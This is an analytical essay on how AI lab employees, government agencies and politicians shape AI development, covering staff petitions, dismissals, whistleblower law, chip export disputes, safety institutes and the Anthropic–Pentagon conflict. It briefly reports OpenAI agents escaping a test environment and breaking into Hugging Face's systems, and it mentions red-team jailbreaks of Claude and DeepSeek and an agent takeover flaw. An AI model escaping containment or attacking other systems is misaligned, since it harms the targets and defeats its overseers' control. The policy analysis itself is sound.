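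Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers with the most to complain about had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt no pressure from lost business or complaints. An AI company that can replace a departing safety researcher is in a similar position. It loses the person most likely to object to the next launch, and its remaining staff are on average more content. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start their company in 2021. OpenAI lost some of its critics when they left, and the company they founded became its competitor.

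Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit in September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his share options would have vested. Because he gave up money by leaving, his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing for AI companies, though that doesn't make his forecast correct.

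*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). But he stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best.

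Hirschman called such attachment *loyalty* and argued that it keeps critics inside, which allows time for voice to work. Hubinger can raise objections repeatedly, while resigning was a protest Coxon could make only once. But managers have little reason to fear losing a critic who will stay whatever happens. Anthropic did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Coxon's posts, but had recently said that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Bernie Sanders, a US senator, responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. It is less clear whether the resignation changed any decision at Anthropic.

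### Why protests spread or fail

An employee deciding whether to sign a letter usually wants to know who else has signed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone.

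If 100 employees each have a threshold for how many colleagues must be protesting before they join, and those thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all 100 will protest. The first protests unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, then those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on. But if the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first employee protests, because nobody else will join a single protester.

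More generally, let *F(n)* be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or less. If *n* people are protesting now, *F(n)* will be protesting at the next step, and the process stops when *F(n) = n*. In the first company *F(n) = n + 1* until everyone has joined, so the protest grows by one person at each step, while in the second *F(1) = 1*, so it stops at one person. The average threshold is 49.50 in the first company and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of staff opinion would hardly distinguish a company about to revolt from one with a single isolated critic. Granovetter argued that an observer can learn little from an outcome about what the people in the crowd wanted.

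Reports on 20 November 2023 put the number of signatures at OpenAI at more than 500, then nearly 600, then 747. This rise fits the model, but signatures would also have accumulated gradually if everyone had decided alone, because people wake up and read their messages at different times. Better evidence of a chain reaction would be employees who refused to sign in the morning and signed in the evening because their colleagues had.

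The model also shows why the first few signatures matter so much. In the second company, persuading any one more person to protest would bring in all the rest. Colleagues may count a respected executive who signs early as more than one person. Organisers can remove the need for anyone to go first by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once there are enough. A pledge that took effect only when all 100 employees had signed would meet every threshold in both companies.

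Staff can also gain influence by making their opinions visible across companies. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about what they saw as government attempts to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reasoning: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

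In Granovetter's model, people can see what others are doing. The economist Timur Kuran studied the opinions that people hide. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term *preference falsification* for expressing a view one does not hold in order to gain a reward or avoid punishment. If most employees hide their doubts, each of them concludes that doubters are rare and has another reason to keep quiet. A small event can then reverse opinion very quickly. Kuran argued that this happened in eastern Europe in 1989, when the collapse of communist governments surprised even their opponents.

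People can hide support for managers as well as opposition to them. Once 747 OpenAI employees had signed for Altman's return in 2023, the 23 who had not signed faced the prospect that they might soon work for him again. Some of the 747 may have signed to avoid being in that position. Murati and Sutskever had criticised Altman in private before they signed, but that doesn't prove they hid their views, because each could have concluded that losing the company would be worse than keeping him. Only an anonymous vote held at the same time could have shown how much pressure employees felt to sign because their names would be listed.

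### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

If these models are right, a company may act against the wishes of most of the people in it. Some writers on AI safety argue from this that responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company. A company interested only in money would consider the end of the world no worse than bankruptcy, so it would prefer a launch with a 1% chance of catastrophe to a delay with a 2% chance of bankruptcy. Hardly any employee would make that choice, but three mechanisms could lead the company to make it anyway.

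Selective hiring can limit dissent among staff. Even without a policy of doing so, a company may recruit people who do not believe in the dangers of AI or who rarely speak up, for instance because interviewers like candidates who are enthusiastic about the product. An engineer who does object and refuses to work on a launch can lose their job, while the company loses a few weeks finding a replacement, so refusal works only if many people do it together.

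Dividing information can have the same effect. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and five teams each notice a different warning sign. Each sign is three times as likely to appear in a dangerous model as in a safe one. A team that knows only its own sign should put the chance of danger at about 3%, and might reasonably carry on. If the signs are independent, someone who knew all five should put it at about 71%. The company could therefore launch a model that most of its staff would have stopped if the teams had shared what they knew.

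An OpenAI employee who answered this argument online agreed that selection is real, but thought it works mostly through people's own choices. Many who fear a catastrophe refuse to join OpenAI, and others become stressed or feel sidelined and leave. At the time, the employee knew of only one person who had arguably lost a job there for acting on such fears, and the circumstances were complicated. The employee also didn't think a taboo was needed to explain why colleagues don't settle their disagreements about the danger. In the employee's view, most people see their work as just a job. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year, and newcomers from Google or Amazon brought their old culture with them.

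A critic replied that if safety-minded people stay away and those already inside feel sidelined, the company is filtering them out, whether or not anyone intends it. The disagreement is mainly about intent, and matters little for predicting what the company will do. Another commenter argued that many employees are doing what they want, because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise take their company's place. The argument about mechanisms could also become impossible to refute, since a believer who finds no sign of biased hiring can always propose a subtler bias. It would be easier to test if companies published anonymous staff surveys on safety and figures on who leaves.

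### What staff changed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, staff at several frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

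thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that supports the petition, includes an early count:

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and another estimate puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500, which would raise its share to nearly 8%. The petition got 350 signatures at OpenAI, compared with 747 for the 2023 letter supporting Altman, when the company was much smaller. The petition described a much greater danger, but it concerned a policy that governments might adopt one day rather than every employee's job that week, as the letter had.

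The petition's mild wording probably helped it attract signatures. According to thezvi, people could sign without endorsing a slowdown now or any particular view of the risks. In Granovetter's terms, a milder demand lowers everyone's threshold for joining. The mild wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Nate Soares, who heads an AI safety research institute, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from a security breach to human extinction.

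OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so staff who signed it were not defying their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally" and said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Staff and management were reacting to the same event, so it is difficult to say who persuaded whom.

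The same difficulty affects larger claims about researchers' influence. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI investor said chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

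OpenAI replied that it has a lot of internal debate but ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. People close to the companies offered a third explanation, that executives had seen the political backlash against AI and decided to shape the coming rules instead of fighting them. These accounts could all be true, and researchers who say they changed the policy have an interest in being believed.

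OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, but dropped the plan after some of the company's researchers openly criticised the group. This is somewhat better evidence of staff influence, because an executive gave up something specific that staff had objected to. But the group also faced criticism outside OpenAI, and without Brockman's own explanation or records of the discussion, the order of events doesn't establish why he changed his mind.

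### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, three days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the three had violated company policies, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

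The three published a letter a week later. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that they worried OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her use of an executive's email account. She wrote that she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

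OpenAI rejected their interpretation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It agreed with their recommendations and said it was still committed to bringing in third-party evaluators. It has not published the specific violations.

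Outsiders can't yet decide between these accounts. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, especially about models that can break into computers. OpenAI had also just accepted a costly objection from its own safety staff, which counts against a general policy of punishing dissent but is compatible with punishing people who take their concerns outside the company. Written reasons from OpenAI would help, as would knowing whether it had dismissed employees who mishandled similar information but hadn't criticised the company. How much access METR gets in future will also be evidence.

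The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account of them is entirely true. Someone who used to feel safe discussing a test result with METR may now want several colleagues to do so first, and Granovetter's example shows that a small change in such thresholds can stop a whole group from acting. Unexplained dismissals also leave employees to guess what they may share, and cautious employees will share less than the company allows. If OpenAI wants its staff to keep talking to evaluators, it could publish a clear rule about what they may share.

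### Unreleased models and the right to report them

Employees' knowledge matters more when the public can't test a model. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside AI companies. The sources said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Some wanted to keep such models for in-house use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

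Anonymous sources who choose to speak to a journalist are not a representative sample, and neither company conceded that its executives were ignoring the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with the company's worried staff that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse by customers, but it leaves employees as almost the only people who can report what the model does.

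Contracts can stop staff from publicly criticising their company, even after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong *non-disparagement agreements*, promises not to criticise the company. People can normally speak more freely once they leave a company, but those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

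The next month, thirteen people, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter alleging that AI companies had retaliated against staff who raised safety concerns. They wanted more protection than existing law gave them, as the title of The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* indicates. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

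California has since closed part of that gap. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff at frontier developers who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them, even if no other law forbids the conduct they report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass reports to their directors at least every quarter, which gives boards a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive.

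These protections cover reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. They do not cover statements to journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer whose job does not involve safety incidents must rely on more general laws, such as the federal rule against obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which helps only if the conduct might break securities law. The European Union protects workers somewhat more widely. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it lets them go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

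## How government agencies compete and divide responsibility for AI

Each government agency tends to see in AI the problem it is equipped to handle, because it has its own legal mission, a budget for certain tasks, limited powers and staff trained in certain routines. The US Defense Department, for example, buys AI, and it treated Anthropic's limits on military use as a supply-chain risk. An employee who reports a dangerous model to the government therefore influences the response by choosing which office to tell. If the model is very good at breaking into computers, intelligence officers may see both a threat to government networks and a tool they could use. A trade department would ask who can buy the chips that run the model, a standards laboratory would ask how to measure its hacking ability, and a prosecutor would look for a crime.

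Agencies compete for authority where their responsibilities overlap, but they may leave a danger unattended if it isn't any agency's responsibility. For example, a standards laboratory might discover that a model deceives its testers but have no power to delay the release.

### Do agencies just want bigger budgets?

The best-known account of what agencies want is the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency tries to get the largest possible budget, since pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with it. The legislature that funds the agency knows how much it values the work but not what the work costs, so the agency can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

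Suppose a legislature funds an office that tests AI models. The legislature values *Q* tests a year at 100*Q* − *Q*² thousand dollars, so each extra test is worth less than the one before. Every test costs $60,000. The legislature would do best with 20 tests, which are worth $1.6 million to it and cost $1.2 million. But the office offers 40 tests for $2.4 million, which is what they are worth to the legislature. The legislature accepts because it is no worse off than with no tests. In general, if the value is *aQ* − *bQ*² and each test costs *c*, the best number for the legislature is (*a* − *c*)/2*b*, and the office delivers twice as many, (*a* − *c*)/*b*, provided the last test still has some value.

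According to The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), Niskanen was troubled that the bureau in this version of the model does too much work but wastes nothing. In 1975 he revised the model so that officials also care about income and perks, which depend partly on the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of the work. The testing office might then offer 30 tests for $2.1 million, spend $1.8 million on them and keep $300,000 for travel and pet projects.

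The main objection is that legislatures have more power over bureaus than the model assumes. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, modelled the budget as a bargain between bureau and legislature. They found that a budget-maximising bureau need not produce too much, and looked for the main causes of government growth in the legislature. McGuire's *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) tested two of Niskanen's predictions, about the demand for public services and for public employees, and found that existing research supported neither. The early AI safety institutes also fit the objection better than the model. Britain's started with £100 million, while the US Congress gave its American counterpart about $10 million in 2024, although the American officials knew far more about AI testing than Congress did.

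Other critics doubt that officials want their agencies to grow. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials gain little from a bigger total budget and prefer interesting policy work close to ministers, so they try to hand routine services to other bodies. James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), thought agencies often value autonomy more than growth. If they are right, agencies will compete to write a national AI strategy, but few will volunteer to inspect data centres.

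### Polaris and the accuracy of missiles

Weapons programmes offer a useful precedent because historians have had decades to interview the people involved. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) studies the US Navy's effort to build a missile with a range of over a thousand miles that a submerged submarine could launch. A Special Projects Office under Admiral William Raborn built and fielded it between 1955 and 1960 (Pryce, 2011, *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*).

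Sapolsky described four strategies by which the office protected Polaris from rivals and overseers. The office stressed how Polaris differed from the Air Force's bombers and missiles, especially that a hidden submarine could survive a surprise attack. It brought possible critics into the programme. It gave up some short-term gains to keep long-term support. It also won a reputation for brilliant management, largely through PERT, a planning technique that uses estimates of how long each task will take to calculate which delays would hold up the whole project.

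When Sapolsky asked who had used PERT, people kept saying it must have been someone else. Laufer (2014) quotes his conclusion: "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed." Outsiders believed in the system, so auditors and budget officials left the programme alone. Sociologists call this gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice *decoupling*. The charts protected engineers who were doing good work, but they would have protected bad work equally well. A legislator impressed by a lab's or an agency's risk dashboard should ask which decisions it has changed.

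Bargaining between institutions also affected the weapons themselves. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who designed and commissioned missile guidance. He argues that missiles became vastly more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s because particular organisations wanted accuracy and found the money for it, not because engineering naturally led there. The Air Force needed a task that the Navy's Polaris missiles could not perform, such as threatening Soviet missile silos with precise land-based missiles. The Navy's missile office had a secure role in threatening cities, which demanded much less precision. Its leaders were wary of stricter accuracy requirements, which could disrupt their schedule and bring them into conflict with the Air Force. The Navy pursued accuracy in earnest only after civilian officials pressed for it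 in the 1970s.

Engineering still mattered in MacKenzie's account, since institutional support alone couldn't make a gyroscope work. But engineers could have improved several things, and institutions decided which improvements got years of funding. Similarly, if an AI agency's standing depends on finding dangerous hacking skills, measurements of hacking will probably improve faster than measurements of deception, even if both are equally feasible.

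### Who decides on AI chip exports

AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and most of the best come from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses their export. Commerce also promotes American business, so its secretary is responsible for both promoting sales and restricting them. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can review licence applications. State focuses on diplomacy, Defense on military use, and Energy on nuclear weapons and scientific computing. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce considers the case and the chair decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior panel, which votes, then to cabinet secretaries and finally to the president.

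This arrangement gives Commerce an advantage even when it is outnumbered, because objectors must take up their superiors' time with every appeal. *House 90 day review report calls for win at all costs approach*, a law firm's summary of a congressional review, says the committee's non-consensus decisions rose by 60% over fiscal years 2017–19. The review recommended majority votes at this first stage, especially for exports to China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Indiana congressman Baird offered in June 2026, would let State, Defense or Energy propose new export rules to the cabinet-level board themselves.

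The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China changed at almost every stage. The chip dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. President Trump approved the sales in December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and in return for a 25% cut for the government. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

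The other departments then reviewed the applications. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* cited a Financial Times report that Commerce had finished its analysis by early February, while State was pressing for tougher conditions. Chinese customers held back orders until they knew the terms. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that by May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chips but had received none. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

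The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler's own staff were under pressure to move faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then Beijing was a larger obstacle to the sales than the conditional rule and licence dispute that had followed the president's approval. It held back its own approvals while H200s piled up in Hong Kong, so few buyers could use the US permission. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed chips of that family to China.

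In the Megaspeed case, by contrast, the president approved a restriction and his administration did not carry it out. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, and American investigators suspect it of diverting banned Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department can put such a company on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get special licences to supply it. Citing six high-level sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, resisted each time. At the November meeting Lutnick warned of a trade war with China, but the Treasury, Defense and State secretaries and the US trade representative all disagreed.

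A week later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that these four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides on additions to the list by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee, and a Commerce bureau writes and publishes the rule. Outsiders can't see whether anyone called a vote before November.

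The sources for this story mostly come from, or sympathise with, the winning side, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. Trump offered a less damaging explanation for the delay, suggesting that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile truce, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In a joint statement included in the same report, Commerce and the Justice Department said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before Justice took the lead in a criminal inquiry. That makes it less likely that Commerce simply protected the company, but it doesn't explain why the listing had to wait.

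Soon after the dispute became public and Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, the bureau announced a rule on renting chips remotely. Unusually, its announcement on 15 November said that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for sales to five countries where diversion is a particular risk, including Malaysia and Singapore.

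Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the official notice cites a significant risk of diversion but does not say that any took place. If that risk was enough to list the company in November, it is unclear what new fact the department had needed since May.

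Allison's aphorism that where you stand depends on where you sit explains only part of this. It fits a department that promotes exports and resists restricting them. But a forecaster who considered only departments would not have predicted that the Treasury would lead the campaign for controls, or that Bessent would still accept some chip sales to China. Within days of the new rule, he said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

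### Two safety institutes with new names

The Commerce Department also houses the American government's AI testers. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain put its institute in its technology ministry, and the United States put its own in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory. Neither institute could block a model's release, and both depended on developers to give them access to models voluntarily.

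In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined how well the models could help with biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to break Claude's safeguards. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tested. The team also got past the Claude safeguards it tested in most cases.

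In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team to work with the interior ministry on studying criminal uses of AI. In June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test for biological, chemical and hacking risks. It was also given the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

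CAISI's report on the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that autumn, shows the change best. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on ability, cost, security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These safety results are useful, but the report compared a foreign rival's products with America's, whereas the 2024 reports assessed new American models' abilities before release.

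The older kind of work also continued. In 2025 CAISI found a way for an attacker to take over the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one working day. The British institute's new name changed its work less than many people in AI safety had feared. It still studies whether models escape human control, as its 2026 finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks shows.

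Both institutes adopted a mission that their new political leaders valued, much as Polaris's managers did when they stressed what only a submarine could do. Outsiders can't easily tell whether staff planned this or ministers imposed it, or what testing the institutes dropped. Many of their results go privately to developers, so when a subject disappears from the published reports, it may have moved into confidential work, or the institutes may have stopped studying it.

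### How Chinese agencies share authority over AI

China also divides authority over AI among bodies with different jobs:

| Body | Main concern | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Online content and data | Require security assessments, register algorithms and chatbots, penalise services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Manufacturing, telecoms and chips | Set industrial policy and technical standards |
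| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research | Fund projects and set rules for ethics review |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Growth and investment | Plan computing capacity and promote the use of AI across the economy |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Competition and standards | Coordinate national and international standards |

The internet regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more standing with other ministries than its place in the government alone would. Its usual work is controlling what people can read online, and it approached chatbots in the same way, as services that publish text. The tests of political content are one result of this approach.

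In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text or images, and invited comments. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had to retrain it within three months so that it would not do so again, but no developer knew how to guarantee this or the accuracy of the data.

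The final rules, published that July, were much easier to meet. They required companies to take effective measures to improve the quality and accuracy of their data, and dropped the three-month deadline and a set of specific fines. They no longer covered research or products not offered to the public in mainland China, and new passages encouraged innovation and shared computing. Providers still had to keep out content that the state forbids, and public chatbots able to influence opinion still needed a security assessment.

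Seven bodies issued the final version, including the internet regulator, the planning agency and the ministries of industry, science, education and public security. The changes suit the agencies responsible for growth and research, which suggests that those agencies bargained for them. But Chinese companies and legal scholars had also criticised the draft in public, and the economy was weak, so the regulator may have decided on the changes without pressure from the other agencies. The published texts show which demands were dropped, but not who objected to them or what the regulator received in exchange.

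Agencies that do not write the main rules can still gain influence, as China's market regulator does through standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the regulator's count of 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities, for which it coordinated 15 technical bodies. This official count measures the agency's activity but doesn't show how many companies follow the standards or whether following them makes a system safer.

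China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer commitment to work on AI legislation. An amended Cybersecurity Law with a short provision on AI took effect in January 2026. That November the planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the planned law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, alongside safety standards from development to deployment. The reports gave no timetable for the law.

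Meanwhile, courts have begun to settle questions that such a law might answer. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that an opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. The opinion sets a harsher standard for robots and other physical systems. Companies can already plan around these standards before the ministries agree.

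The planning agency's announcement may mean that officials now treat AI law as a matter of economic policy more than of online content, or it may mean only that this agency was the one holding a press conference. In Washington, six people described a closed meeting to reporters within a week. Foreign observers rarely get comparable accounts from inside Chinese ministries, so they compare drafts, note which bodies sign them and watch who enforces the rules afterwards. They would learn much more from a public draft of the AI law, which would have to specify which agency can inspect a developer's models and which can order the developer to stop.

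## How elected politicians press AI companies, and how companies press back

Elected politicians set the laws and budgets that agencies work under, but presidents and legislators can also press an AI company directly. They can offer it a contract, attach conditions to the contract or cancel it. They can designate the company a security risk, which shuts it out of some government work and worries its other customers. A president can, without waiting for Congress, order federal agencies to stop using a company's product. The president can also compel a company to supply its product under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Legislators can pass a law, or threaten to pass one to get concessions from the company.

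Companies press back by lobbying officials, paying for election campaigns and drafting bills. A legislator with a small staff may welcome a finished draft, and whoever writes it chooses the definitions that others debate. A company can also refuse to supply the government, though this puts little pressure on the government if a rival will take the contract.

### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

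American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things with Claude that it forbade to the public, such as offensive hacking. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a person deciding.

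According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but wanted to keep those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, argued over them by email for three months. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term, and newspapers began reporting on the dispute.

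At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

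At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal paperwork came on 3 March, under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael still sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

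The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability in combat. Elected officials and the laws they pass decide what the military may do, and a commander can't pause an operation to find out whether a supplier approves. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests, and those refusals had already blocked work at a federal health agency using the commercial version. The America First Policy Institute supports the administration's position, and in its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may decline government business but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on.

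Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets, and that existing law was not written to account for how much AI could reveal about people from data the government can already collect. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed. Anthropic did not claim a right to direct operations, and said it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence in the Californian case.

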